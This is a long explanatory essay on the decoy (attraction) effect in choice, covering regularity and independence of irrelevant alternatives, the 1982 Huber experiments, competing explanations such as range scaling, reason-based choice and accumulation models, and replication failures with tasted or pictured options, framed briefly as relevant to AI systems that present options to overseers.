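# Decoy Options: The Attraction Effect, Its Failed Replications, and What They Imply for AI That Proposes Options

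## What a decoy is and which rule of choice it breaks

A decoy is an option that almost nobody chooses but that changes what people choose from the rest. It is clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than another. Adding it is supposed to push people towards the alternative that beats it, which researchers call the attraction effect (also the decoy effect, or the asymmetric dominance effect). Marketing researchers at Duke University reported the effect in the early 1980s, and psychologists and economists took it up because it contradicts an assumption in most mathematical models of choice. How widely it applies is disputed. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that it typically fails to appear when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. The dispute matters wherever one party draws up the options and another picks, as when a shop decides what to offer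 its customers or an AI system proposes plans to a human overseer, the person who approves, rejects or chooses among them.

A reviewer scores two laptops out of ten for speed and battery life. One scores (8, 4) and the other (4, 8), so which is better depends on what the buyer cares about. These two laptops make up the core set. A third laptop, which scores (7, 3), is then added. It is worse than the (8, 4) laptop on both counts. It is faster than the (4, 8) laptop, 7 to 4, but has worse battery life, 3 to 8.

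One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. So (8, 4) dominates (7, 3), but (4, 8) does not. This relation is called asymmetric dominance. Here (7, 3) is the decoy, (8, 4) is the target that the decoy is meant to favour, and (4, 8) is the competitor. The attraction effect is an increase in the target's choice share (the percentage of choosers who pick it) when the decoy is added to the option set. If the decoy is (3, 7) instead, the two original laptops trade roles.

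An option can meet this definition and still lose to both of the others. A buyer who adds up the scores gets 12, 12 and 10, and so ranks the decoy last. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, therefore define asymmetric dominance by how people choose between pairs of options. They pick the target over the decoy nearly every time, but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy. On that definition, (7, 3) is a proper decoy only for people who compare the laptops one attribute at a time.

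### Two rules about adding options

The assumption that the attraction effect contradicts is regularity. It holds that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. For any option x in a set S, and any added option d:

P(x | S with d added) ≤ P(x | S)

A restaurant that puts fish on the menu may lose some steak orders to it. It should not find itself selling more steak.

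Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a more demanding rule. It requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer:

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | S with d added) / P(y | S with d added)

Economists use the same name for several other conditions, so Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues prefer to call this one the constant ratio rule in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*.

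Any pattern of choices that breaks regularity also breaks independence. If independence holds and the new option takes a share q of all choices, the old options divide the remaining 1 − q in their old proportions. The share of x then becomes (1 − q) × P(x | S), which cannot exceed its old share, P(x | S). So if adding a decoy raises the target's share, the choices break both rules.

A choice pattern can violate independence without violating regularity. Suppose half of a group of listeners choose a Debussy recording and half choose a recording of a Beethoven symphony, and the shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony. The Debussy listeners keep their choice and the Beethoven listeners divide evenly between the two versions, so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. The odds of choosing Debussy over the first Beethoven recording have risen from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence.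 Regularity still holds because neither original recording gained share.

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky made this pattern the basis of his similarity hypothesis, the idea that a new option takes the most choices from the options that resemble it. In his model, elimination by aspects, the chooser picks one desirable feature at a time and discards every option that lacks it. As Davis-Stober and colleagues point out, the model accounts for similarity effects and still obeys regularity. In 1977 Duncan Luce, whose own theory of choice was based on constant ratios, remarked that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had yet refuted.

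### The 1982 experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to refute regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Hypothetical exceptions were already known. If lobster is the most expensive dish on a menu, a diner who always avoids the most expensive dish becomes more likely to order it once a more expensive dish is added. But that diner is following a rule about the menu as a whole, and Huber and colleagues wanted a violation that needed no such rule. They also expected the opposite of what Tversky's similarity hypothesis predicts, which is that the target would lose the most choices to the decoy because the two are usually similar.

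They had a theoretical reason to look at dominated options. Many models give each option a single number and derive the choice between any two from the distance between their numbers. If nobody ever picks the decoy over the target, the target's number must be infinitely far above the decoy's. But some people pick the competitor over the target and some pick the decoy over the competitor, so both of those distances must be finite, and no single scale can fit all three distances. Researchers had mostly avoided the problem by leaving dominated options out of their tests.

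The participants, 153 graduate and undergraduate business students, made hypothetical choices in six product classes: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, instant film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. For beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating from a blind taste test, and the students knew nothing else about the brands. The target might cost $1.80 and have a quality rating of 50, while the competitor might cost $2.60 and have a rating of 70.

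Huber and colleagues varied where they placed the decoy. Some decoys extended the range of the attribute on which the target was weak. For example, adding a beer at the target's price with a quality of 40 means the target is no longer the lowest-quality beer on the list. Other decoys filled in the range of the attribute on which the target was strong, such as by adding a price between the two existing ones. Others did both, as (7, 3) does in the laptop example.

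| Position of the decoy | Beer decoy (price, quality) | Similar decoy for the target (8, 4) | Average gain in target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the range of the weak attribute | $1.80, 40 | (8, 3) | 13 points |
| Extends that range further | $1.80, 30 | (8, 2) | 13 points |
| Fills in the range of the strong attribute | $2.20, 50 | (7, 4) | 4 points |
| Does both | $2.20, 40 | (7, 3) | 8 points |

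Over all products and positions the target gained 9.2 percentage points on average, and it gained in 18 of the 24 combinations. Students picked the decoy about 2% of the time. The 4-point gain was not statistically significant, although the target dominates that decoy just as surely as it dominates the others, and Huber and colleagues concluded that dominance as such may count for less than the decoy's position. (Why position should matter at all is a question about mechanism, and they offered several candidates without choosing between them.)

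Results varied widely around the average, from a loss of 9 points for one restaurant to a gain of 37 for one television set, with almost no change for lotteries. Each combination was tested on 33 to 40 students.

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1981), a draft from seven months earlier, put the average gain at 7 points rather than 9.2. The draft counted every student, while the revised paper left out the few who had picked the decoy and compared the target with the competitor alone, as the smaller groups in its table show. Regularity concerns the target's share of all choices, so 7 points is the better measure of how far the students broke it.

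In a separate test that followed individuals, 93 of the students chose again two weeks after the first session, this time without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it, a much smaller gap, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students repeating their earlier answers. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63% favoured the target when the decoy was present, which is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.05). But under a strict test of regularity, a move from the target to the decoy also counts as a loss for the target, which lowers the figure to 59% and makes the result only marginal (p < 0.10).

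The study found violations of regularity using stylised options and imaginary purchases. It gives stronger evidence that group choices shifted than that any one person changed their mind.

### Two ways to measure the effect

The most direct experiment shows some people the core set and other people the core set plus the decoy. This matches the definition of the attraction effect, and a rise in the target's share directly violates regularity. However, adding the decoy also increases the number of options from two to three. A longer list may make people slightly more careless in choosing between the options they take seriously. Shares would then move towards an even split, and a target that only 30% of people preferred would gain share whether or not it dominated another option. An experimenter can guard against this by making each core option the target in turn.

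The other design keeps the number of options at three. One group sees (8, 4) and (4, 8) with the decoy (7, 3), and another group sees the same pair with the mirror-image decoy (3, 7). The experimenter compares the share of people who choose (8, 4) in each group. Set size and general carelessness are the same in both groups, so neither can explain a difference in that share. Davis-Stober and colleagues argue that this comparison measures an effect related to the original but distinct from it, and that the literature often confuses the two.

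If the odds between (8, 4) and (4, 8) differ between the groups, independence of irrelevant alternatives has failed, because it requires the ratio to stay the same. Regularity requires that neither option's share beside its own decoy exceed its share in the core set. The two core-set shares add up to 100%. If the options' shares beside their own decoys add up to more than that, regularity has failed for at least one of them, even if nobody tested the core set.

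The mirror-image comparison can show an attraction effect even when a decoy lowers its target's share. Suppose that 60% of people choose (8, 4) from the core set, 55% choose it when (7, 3) is added, and 45% choose it when (3, 7) is added instead. The mirror-image comparison gives a 10-point advantage to the option with the decoy beside it, and most papers would report an attraction effect. But adding (7, 3) to the core set lowers its target's share by 5 points, which is called a repulsion effect. Repulsion also breaks regularity if nobody picks the decoy, because the competitor must then have gained what the target lost. Rath and colleagues note a growing number of studies that report weak or reversed effects. Only a comparison with the core set can show whether a given decoy raised or lowered its target's share.

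The 1982 average is in effect a mirror-image result, because each of the two options in a product class took a turn as the target. Their core-set shares add up to 100%, so the average gain does not depend on how those shares were split. This is fortunate, because the core-set figures came from the session two weeks later, partly from students who had already seen the decoys. Huber and colleagues conceded in their draft that such a mixture was not strictly suitable for a statistical test. The target's share in the draft averaged 51% in one role and 63% in the other. These add up to 114%, which passes the 100% test without using the core-set figures.

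A mirror-image comparison of the 1982 choices would therefore show a gap of about 18 points, rather than the 9.2 points the paper reports. Two studies can find the same behaviour but publish numbers that differ by a factor of two because they use different comparisons.

Both designs can mislead if too many people choose the decoy. A new option normally takes customers from the old ones, and it may also shift the balance between those that remain. Huber and colleagues called these effects substitution and distortion, and argued that earlier tests had found no violations of regularity because substitution outweighed any distortion. Distortion is easy to see if the decoy draws 2% of choices, but substitution can hide it if the decoy draws 10%. Suppose the target and competitor start with 50% each, and the decoy takes 10 points, all from the competitor. The target now has 50%, the competitor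 40% and the decoy 10%. Measured against the competitor alone, the target has risen from 50% to almost 56%, even though no more people chose it.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss an effect that is there. Suppose the decoy takes 10 points from the target but also moves 8 points from the competitor to the target. The target's share falls from 50% to 48%, so regularity appears to hold, although the decoy has changed many people's choices. When many participants choose the decoy, they may also have failed to notice that the target dominates it, or cared about something the experimenter had not listed. *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect* (Mishra, Umesh and Stem, 1993), a study of beer, cars and television sets, includes the decoy's share among seven variables that account for much of the variation in the effect.

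*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, shows how much the result depends on which share is measured. Adding a decoy reliably raised the target's share relative to the competitor, but only weakly raised its share of all choices. The evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity, the rule the 1982 experiments were designed to break.

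The same meta-analysis covers the compromise effect, in which adding an undominated option makes an existing one look like the middle course. For example, adding (10, 2) to a choice between (8, 4) and (4, 8) would make (8, 4) look like the middle course.

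## Why a worse option can help the option next to it

A decoy might change how much weight people give to each attribute, or it might change how they choose. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, observed that decades of research had not distinguished between these two possibilities. The decoy might also give people real information about the other options. The same three laptops are enough to compare these ideas. With speed listed before battery life, the target is (8, 4), the competitor is (4, 8) and the decoy is (7, 3).

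### Range scaling

Range scaling judges each option against the lowest and highest values in the option set. An option's score on an attribute is its distance above the lowest value, divided by the range:

score = (speed − lowest speed) / speed range + (battery − lowest battery) / battery range

In the core set, both attributes run from 4 to 8. The target is the best on speed and the worst on battery life, so it scores 1 + 0 = 1.0. The competitor scores 0 + 1 = 1.0, so the two are tied. The decoy has a battery score of 3, which widens the battery range from four points to five. The speed range doesn't change. The target is now a fifth of the way up the battery range and scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, while the competitor still scores 1.0. The target is still four points behind the competitor on battery life, but those points count for less on the wider range.

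Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, suggest a biological reason for this. Neurons fire between zero and a few hundred times a second. If firing rates represent value, the brain has to fit the values of all the options present into that range, so a wider spread of options makes any two of them harder to tell apart. On this account, the buyer still makes a mistake, since neither of the original laptops has changed, but the mistake comes from the limited range of firing rates.

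Range scaling implies that a decoy at (7, 4) should have no effect, because it extends neither range, and that a decoy at (8, 2) should have a larger effect than one at (8, 3). The 1982 experiments support the first prediction, since the gain from the decoy at (7, 4) was not statistically significant. They do not support the second, since the decoys at (8, 2) and (8, 3) worked equally well.

The focusing model of Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl assumes the opposite, that people pay more attention to an attribute when the options differ more on it. In its simplest form, the weight on an attribute equals the attribute's range. Both laptops in the core set then score 8 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 48. Adding the decoy raises the weight on battery life to 5, which favors the competitor. It now scores 4 × 4 + 8 × 5 = 56, while the target scores 8 × 4 + 4 × 5 = 52.

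### Counting pairwise wins

People may ignore the size of the differences and count how many comparisons each option wins. In the core set, the target beats the competitor on speed and loses on battery life, so the tally is 1 to 1. Adding the decoy makes the tally 3 to 2 in the target's favor, because the target beats the decoy on both attributes and the competitor beats the decoy only on battery life.

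Since the size of a win doesn't matter, a much worse decoy such as (5, 0) gives the same tally of 3 to 2. But counting wins doesn't fit the 1982 results well. If a tie counts as half a win, decoys at (8, 3) and (7, 4) both give a tally of 2.5 to 2, so they should work equally well, and less well than (7, 3). In the 1982 results, (8, 3) worked best of the three and (7, 4) worst.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, turn a closely related idea into a formal rule of choice. The rule ranks the options on each attribute, with the worst option getting 1, and averages the ranks according to how much attention each attribute receives. If a is the attention paid to speed and b the attention paid to battery life, the probabilities are:

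| Option | Core set | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (2a + b) / 6 | (3a + 2b) / 12 |
| Competitor | (a + 2b) / 6 | (a + 3b) / 12 |
| Decoy | – | (2a + b) / 12 |

The remaining probability is the chance that the person picks nothing. The competitor leads in the core set if a < b, and the target leads with the decoy added if a > b/2. So when a is between b/2 and b, adding the decoy reverses the order of the two laptops, even though the attributes and the attention paid to them stay fixed. Basu Mallik and colleagues show that a rule that rewards only first place on each attribute cannot produce this reversal.

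They call this reversal the attraction effect, but it is weaker than the effect the 1982 experiments were designed to find. With a = 0.8 and b = 1, adding the decoy lowers the target's probability from 43% to 37% and the competitor's from 47% to 32%. The reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but not regularity, because under this rule a third option can never raise the share of either original option. The decoy itself takes 22% of choices in this example, whereas real decoys are supposed to take almost none. The rule also cannot make a middle option the most popular of three, so it does not produce the compromise effect.

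In Ronayne and Brown's model (*Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling*, 2016), a shopper thinks of a handful of other products that might be on the market, and each option scores a point only for products it dominates outright. The decoy gives the target one point and also makes the shopper imagine more products like the decoy, many of which the target dominates too. Ronayne and Brown tested this with 1,200 online participants. Showing people a selection of market options beforehand moved their later choices in the predicted direction, and the options in a choice set influenced their estimates of what the wider market looked like. Whether such a shopper is making an error depends on whether the options on offer are a fair guide to the market.

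Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson's 1993 model also compares options, but in pairs and using the sizes of the differences. It scores each option by its advantages over a rival as a fraction of all the differences between them. The target has only advantages over the decoy at (7, 3), so it scores 1 in that comparison. The competitor is 5 points ahead on battery life and 3 behind on speed, so it scores 5/8. If the decoy is farther away, at (5, 0), the competitor's score rises to 8/9, which nearly closes the gap. So nearby decoys should work best under this model, while range scaling favours distant ones.

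Soltani and colleagues tested this by showing participants three gambles for eight seconds, then removing one and giving them two seconds to choose between the other two. Decoys close to one of the gambles had no significant effect (p = 0.69), while distant ones had a strong effect. This favours range scaling, but the comparison also included decoys that were better than one of the gambles, and participants could not choose the decoy on the trials that counted. *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns* later extended the model by adding shifts of attention between attributes to the range adjustment.

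### Choosing by reasons

Someone who can't decide whether speed matters more than battery life may look for an argument that settles it. The decoy supplies one, because the target is plainly better than the decoy. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that this argument breaks the tie, and that it should especially attract people who have to defend their choice to others. They may not know whether their critics care more about speed or battery life, but nobody can dispute that (8, 4) beats (7, 3).

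Simonson tested this on 372 students who chose among beers and cars. He promised some of them total confidentiality. He told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name, that the class would evaluate them, and that they might have to justify them. Averaged over both beers and both cars, the decoy raised the target's share by about 9 points among students who expected privacy and by about 20 points among those who expected an audience. In the mirror-image comparison, the gap grew from about 24 points to 41. (The threat was not even very convincing: asked how likely they were to have to justify their choices, the second group averaged 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.)

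The audience helped the better beer more than the cheap, lower-quality one. When each beer was shown with its own decoy, the better beer's share of choices rose from 67% in private to 87% in public, while the cheap beer's share rose only from 42% to 44%. Simonson suspected that students expected their classmates to approve of the better beer. If so, a decoy gives people only one of several reasons to choose an option, and knowing what their critics prefer can outweigh it.

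He also asked 100 other students to predict how the class would react to particular choices. They thought choosing an option that dominated another would attract less criticism and be easier to justify. Finally, he recorded 21 graduate students thinking aloud. One had rated the importance of distance in choosing a supermarket at 10 out of 10, and variety at 4. The student first picked the nearest shop, then noticed that a more distant one was better than a third shop on both distance and variety, and switched to it.

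That student let an irrelevant comparison override a stated preference, which looks like a clear mistake. Across all the recordings, students picked the target in 68 of 82 decisions. In 41 of those 68, they did not start by saying that one attribute mattered more, and only 39% of these 41 choices matched the importance ratings they had given earlier. But picking the target does no harm if the two best options are equally good, and the option that is easiest to defend may be the right choice for someone who wants to avoid criticism.

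### A test that separates weights from reasons

Castillo's experiment used decoys for which the explanations lead to different predictions. In 2016, 207 participants in Nottingham chose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of £7 and a 55% chance of £12.50. The ordinary decoy for the safer gamble was a 75% chance of £6. A sealed envelope drawn at the start determined which one of each participant's 28 choices would be paid, and participants threw the dice themselves.

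Castillo then designed decoys that doubled the range of the target's weak attribute. Some were still dominated only by the target. Others were dominated by both the target and the competitor, so they gave no reason to prefer either. In the laptop example, these two kinds of decoy would be (5, 0) and (4, 0), respectively. The last column of the table gives the mirror-image comparison between different groups of participants.

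| Laptop equivalent | Range scaling (target to competitor) | Wider range, more weight | Choice by reasons | Castillo's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 1.2 to 1.0 | 52 to 56 | Helps target | +6.8 points |
| (5, 0) | 1.5 to 1.0 | 64 to 80 | Helps target | +4.6 points |
| (4, 0) | 1.5 to 1.0 | 64 to 80 | No effect | −3.8 points |

Range scaling predicts these results poorly. Doubling the range did not strengthen the effect, and when the competitor dominated the decoy too, the effect disappeared or reversed. Choice by reasons correctly predicts the first two rows but does not explain a negative result in the third. Castillo suggests that dominance draws people towards the target, while a wider range makes them care more about the stretched attribute, which draws them towards the competitor.

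The evidence for that second force is weaker than for the first. The results in the second and third rows are significant only at the 10% level. When the same people's choices were compared across two booklets, there was a reversal of 9.1 points if the decoy for the safer gamble came first, but a shift of 1.3 points in the opposite direction if it came second. Participants drifted towards safer gambles as the session went on, which would produce this difference. Averaging the two orders removes a steady drift and leaves a reversal of 3.9 points, almost the same as in the table. A regression that controlled for differences between participants found a clear reversal, but only for the decoy attached to the riskier gamble.

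The ordinary attraction effect was also smaller than expected. In the same-person comparison it averaged 7.2%, against 24.1% in Kaisa Herne's 1999 experiment, the closest precedent. Castillo's introduction describes the effect as roughly half the size reported in earlier work, but it is less than a third of Herne's figure. Castillo's experiment had higher stakes, and its riskier gamble was worth 20% more on average than the safer one, while Herne's gambles were of equal value. Either difference could have made people less susceptible to the decoy. Compared with the core set, the ordinary decoy raised the safer gamble's share by 5.3 points, mostly because of a single pair of gambles, and the riskier gamble's share by only 1 point.

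People also differ widely in ways these averages don't show. Castillo classed 100 of the 207 participants as consistent because they made the same or nearly the same choices whichever decoy was present. Another 68 behaved as choice by reasons predicts. Only 3 fitted the idea that a wider range makes an attribute count for less, and 10 responded to dominance where it existed but otherwise gave more weight to the stretched attribute. The remaining 26 fitted no pattern. If this is typical, the average effect is small because a minority of people respond to the decoy and a large group don't.

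### Accumulating a preference over time

The explanations so far compare the options all at once. Accumulation models instead assume that attention moves between attributes, that each option builds up a running total, and that the person chooses whichever option is ahead when they stop. A leading example is multialternative decision field theory, which Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 2001. Leaving out random noise, its update rule for option i is:

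P_i(t + 1) = s × P_i(t) + v_i(t) − Σ k_ij × P_j(t)

v_i(t) = m_i(t) − average of m_j(t) over the other options

Here P_i is the running total and s is the share of it that carries over from one moment to the next. m_i is option i's score on whichever attribute has the person's attention, so v_i measures how far the option is ahead of the others at that moment. The last term of the first equation sums over the other options j and makes the options suppress one another, with a larger k_ij for options that are more alike.

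When attention is on speed, the target gets 8 − 5.5 = 2.5, the competitor gets −3.5 and the decoy gets 1. When attention is on battery life, they get −1.5, 4.5 and −3. If each attribute gets half of the attention, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the target and competitor are still tied after the comparisons. The suppression term breaks the tie. The decoy's total tends to become negative, and subtracting a negative number boosts the other options, mostly the target because it is most like the decoy. If the decoy's total has reached −5 and its link to the target is 0.02, the target gains an extra 0.1 at the next step, while the more distant competitor gains almost nothing.

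Other accumulation models explain the effect differently. In the leaky competing accumulator of Marius Usher and James McClelland, disadvantages count for more than advantages. The competitor has two large disadvantages, because it is slower than both the target and the decoy, while the target has only one. In the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, each option races separately towards a threshold, and people give more weight to comparisons between similar values. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) presents a model that relies on attention instead of a race. Noticing the decoy brings the target to mind, so people can come to consider the target either directly or through the decoy.

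In all of these explanations, the effect is a by-product of how the mind compares options. Usher and McClelland took it as evidence that human choice is not fully rational.

### The decoy as information

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*. They argue that a chooser who is unsure how much each option is worth should take a decoy into account, because how the options rank on each attribute is evidence about their value.

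Suppose, for simplicity, that scores on the laptop market are spread evenly between 0 and 10, speed and battery life are unrelated, and a buyer can see only how the laptops rank on each attribute. The higher of two random scores averages about 6.7 and the lower about 3.3, so both laptops in the core set have an expected total of 10. With the decoy added, the expected scores on each attribute are 7.5, 5 and 2.5, from best to worst. The target ranks first on speed and second on battery life, for an expected total of 12.5. The competitor ranks last on speed and first on battery life, for an expected total of 10. A buyer who knows only the rankings should therefore choose the target.

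These totals are also proportional to the sums of the laptops' ranks, 5 for the target and 4 for the competitor. Adding up ranks is therefore the best this buyer can do. A buyer who knows the exact scores and values both attributes equally already knows that (8, 4) and (4, 8) are tied, and learns nothing from the decoy.

The full model deals with gambles, each offering a probability p of winning an amount v. The chooser makes a rough calculation of each gamble's value, M_i, and separately observes R, the order of the probabilities and of the prizes:

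M_i = p_i^α × U(v_i) + random error

choose the option with the highest E(p_i × v_i | M, R)

U(v) is how much the person values the prize, α allows them to distort probabilities, and E(… | M, R) is the average value of the gamble given both observations. In simulations, a chooser who used both observations earned more than one who used only the calculation, as long as the calculation contained some error. The attraction effect vanished when calculation was perfect, grew as calculation got worse, and shrank as mistakes about the order became more common.

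Howes and colleagues compared the model with a 1991 experiment by Douglas Wedell, in which people chose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. With three settings adjusted to fit the data, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the observed results on average. It correctly predicted an effect for three positions of the decoy and none for the position in which both gambles dominated the decoy. When they fitted only the rate at which people switched away from the target and used the model to predict the attraction effect, it got the pattern right but overestimated the size.

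The argument rests on a strong assumption. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* explains that a decoy is informative if the chooser regards all the alternatives as samples from a common environment. A laptop that a seller invents to be slightly worse than the target is not a sample from the market, so its position gives no information about how the target compares with the market. A habit that helps people choose among options they come across by chance can therefore mislead them when someone has planted one. The benefit also depends on the environment. In the simulations, the effect shrank quickly once probabilities and prizes were almost perfectly opposed, and it turned negative when every gamble had the same expected value.

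### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations differ on what happens as a decoy gets worse. Range scaling predicts a stronger effect, Tversky and Simonson's model predicts a weaker one, and simple counting predicts no change. The evidence is mixed. Soltani and colleagues found that distant decoys worked better, while Castillo and the 1982 experiments found no clear gain from distance. People may differ in which decoys affect them more. Among the 68 participants whom Castillo linked to reason-based choice, 30 responded more to nearby decoys and 28 to distant ones.

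Having an audience should matter most if people choose the option they can most easily justify, and Simonson's results support this. Telling people that the decoy was planted should weaken the effect if they treat the decoy as information, but should make no difference if their neurons are adjusting to a wider range of values. Accumulation models predict that the effect grows over time, which researchers can test by limiting people's time to choose or tracking their eye movements.

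The most useful test is whether the attributes have to be easy to compare. Someone choosing by reasons or counting wins has to notice that the target beats the decoy. Two numbers in a table make that obvious, but two photographs of hotel rooms may not. The informational account also requires that people know which option is ahead on each attribute but are unsure of the options' value, so they find it hard to say which is better overall. A list of prices and quality ratings fits that description well.

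Range scaling can work without anyone noticing dominance. It should work for sweetness or brightness as well as for printed numbers, if the decoy differs enough for people to sense the wider range. If people can sense the wider range but the attraction effect still disappears when they taste or see the options, range scaling is unlikely to be its main cause.

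## Replication failures with realistic options and the replies to them

Most of the experiments supporting the attraction effect describe each option with two numbers. For *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin ran 38 studies to test what happens when people can taste, touch or see what they are choosing. A decoy produced a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases where people had only numbers, and in two of the five where a picture, a verbal description or direct experience was added to the numbers. In the remaining 27 cases, at least one attribute had no number, usually because people could taste or see it, and none produced a significant attraction effect.

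If anything, this count understates their case. It leaves out the picture versions of four studies that ran the same choice once with numbers and once with pictures, as well as a study that used words in place of a quality rating. None of these five comparisons found an attraction effect either, which brings the total to 0 of 32.

### Drinks, jelly beans and mouldy fruit

Nineteen of the studies compared people who chose from a core set of options with people who chose from the same set plus a decoy. Some participants tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, with or without a half-strength grape drink. Others picked a jelly bean from a set that might include one flavoured like dirt or earwax, or a piece of fruit from a set that might include a mouldy orange. In a choice between the films *Grease* and *Speed*, the decoy was *Grease 2*.

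The decoys did not help. The target's share fell in 14 of the 19 studies, rose in three and stayed the same in two. Only one of these changes was significant, and it was a repulsion effect: Volvic Spring Water fell from 70% to 52% when a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water joined the list. (The test was a strict one. Frederick and colleagues counted the people who chose the decoy in whichever way made an effect hardest to claim.)

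Averaged over the 19 studies, the target's share fell by about 6 points and about 6% of people chose the decoy, so the competitor's share stayed about the same. This would happen if the people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the target and nobody else changed their choice. But such substitution can hide an attraction effect, as the arithmetic of the 1982 experiments showed. The most useful studies are therefore the five in which no more than 2% of people chose the decoy. In those, the target's share changed by +5, +1, 0, −3 and −18 points.

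Frederick, Lee and Baskin had a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose one car gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second gets 35 and costs $35,000, and a third gets 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first car and the second, and $7,000 between the second and the third. The third car makes the second look like good value, but people can work that out only if they have numbers for both attributes. Range scaling has a similar difficulty with flavours, because a weak grape drink does not obviously make grape's lack of cherry flavour seem smaller.

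### The same choice in numbers and in pictures

The stronger evidence that numbers matter comes from studies that kept the options the same and changed only how people learned about them. Comparing grape drinks with televisions can't prove it, because the two products differ in too many other ways.

| Choice | Probability or quality shown as | Target without decoy | Target with decoy | Chose the decoy |
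|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Number | 14% | 28% | 2% |
| Gambles, first study | Wheel | 24% | 26% | 0% |
| Gambles, second study | Number | 21% | 37% | Under 1% |
| Gambles, second study | Wheel | 34% | 35% | Under 1% |
| Televisions | Rating | 33% | 57% | 2% |
| Televisions | Image | 53% | 35% | 2% |
| Televisions, large rerun | Rating | 29% | 28% | 16% |
| Televisions, large rerun | Image | 24% | 17% | 13% |
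| Orange juice | Rating | 26% | 56% | 1% |
| Orange juice | Rating and description | 14% | 26% | 1% |
| Orange juice | Description | 26% | 22% | 4% |

In the first gamble study, 507 people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507, which has both a lower probability and a smaller prize than the second gamble, the target. Half the participants read the probabilities as percentages. The others saw a wheel with a shaded region and imagined winning if a spinning pointer landed there. The decoy doubled the target's share among people who read percentages but hardly changed it among those who saw wheels. A second study, with 791 people and smaller prizes, found the same pattern.

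A significant result next to a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two differ. In a direct comparison of the published counts, the decoy helped more with numbers than with wheels (p ≈ 0.09 in the first study and p ≈ 0.02 in the second). Together, these results are good evidence that the format mattered.

They also address the worry that a longer list makes people more careless. The risky gamble was less popular in every group, so carelessness should also have raised its share when the gambles were shown as wheels.

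The two formats gave almost the same shares once the decoy was present, 28% and 26% in the first study and 37% and 35% in the second. They differed in the core set, where people who read percentages were more reluctant to take the risky gamble. So a wheel might change how people feel about risk even without a decoy, more than it blocks the decoy's influence.

A third gamble study showed wheels to all 511 participants and asked half of them to estimate the probabilities before choosing. Their estimates were good, averaging 71% for the safe gamble and 28% for the risky one. Estimating first did not produce an attraction effect. The target's share fell from 29% to 23% in that group, and from 40% to 30% among people who chose first and estimated afterwards. This counts against range scaling, at least in its simplest form, because these people could evidently perceive the probabilities and the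 prizes were still in dollars.

The television study at first seemed to have the most striking result. Its 240 participants, at MIT and Singapore Management University, chose between a $503 set with a picture rating of 8.0 and the target, a $350 set with a rating of 5.5. The decoy had a rating of only 3.5 and cost $339, slightly less than the target (a strict decoy would not have been cheaper). When participants saw ratings, the decoy raised the target's share by 24 percentage points. When they saw images of different sharpness and colour instead, the target's share fell by 18 points, a repulsion effect that just missed significance (p = 0.07).

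Frederick and colleagues then put the question to 4,033 web users, who had to answer it before they could go on reading. The apparent repulsion effect disappeared and, on a plain reading, so did the attraction effect. With ratings, the target's share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it. But too many people had chosen the decoy, presumably because they were clicking anything to get back to their page.

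To get round this, Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was clicking at random. In the group with ratings, that was 161 people out of about 1,000. Random clicking should also have given each of the other two televisions about 161 choices, making 483 random answers in all. They removed these answers and the same number from the group that saw only two televisions. Among the remaining answers, the target's share rose from 10% without the decoy to 23% with it. The same correction for the images gave 8% and 7%.

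The correction is reasonable, but it discards almost half of the answers and assumes that nobody really wanted the cheapest television. The large rerun is one of the four successes counted among the five purely numeric cases. Regularity concerns the target's share of all choices, so by that measure only three of the five cases showed a clear violation.

In a further study, 1,945 people saw the images and also rated them. The decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41% among those who rated them first, and from 34% to 37% among those who chose first. The difference between these gains could easily be due to chance, but the study came to count as evidence that numbers restore the effect because only the gain among those who rated first was significant.

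The orange juice in the table comes from a 1987 experiment by Srinivasan Ratneshwar, Allan Shocker and David Stewart. They found that the attraction effect often shrank when they put a verbal description, such as "Distinct processed-orange character with slight flavor of fermented oranges", next to each quality rating. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the experiment, the decoy still worked with the description present, but it stopped working when they removed the rating and left only the description and the price. However, the juices always appeared in the same order, so adding the decoy also put the target in the middle of the list.

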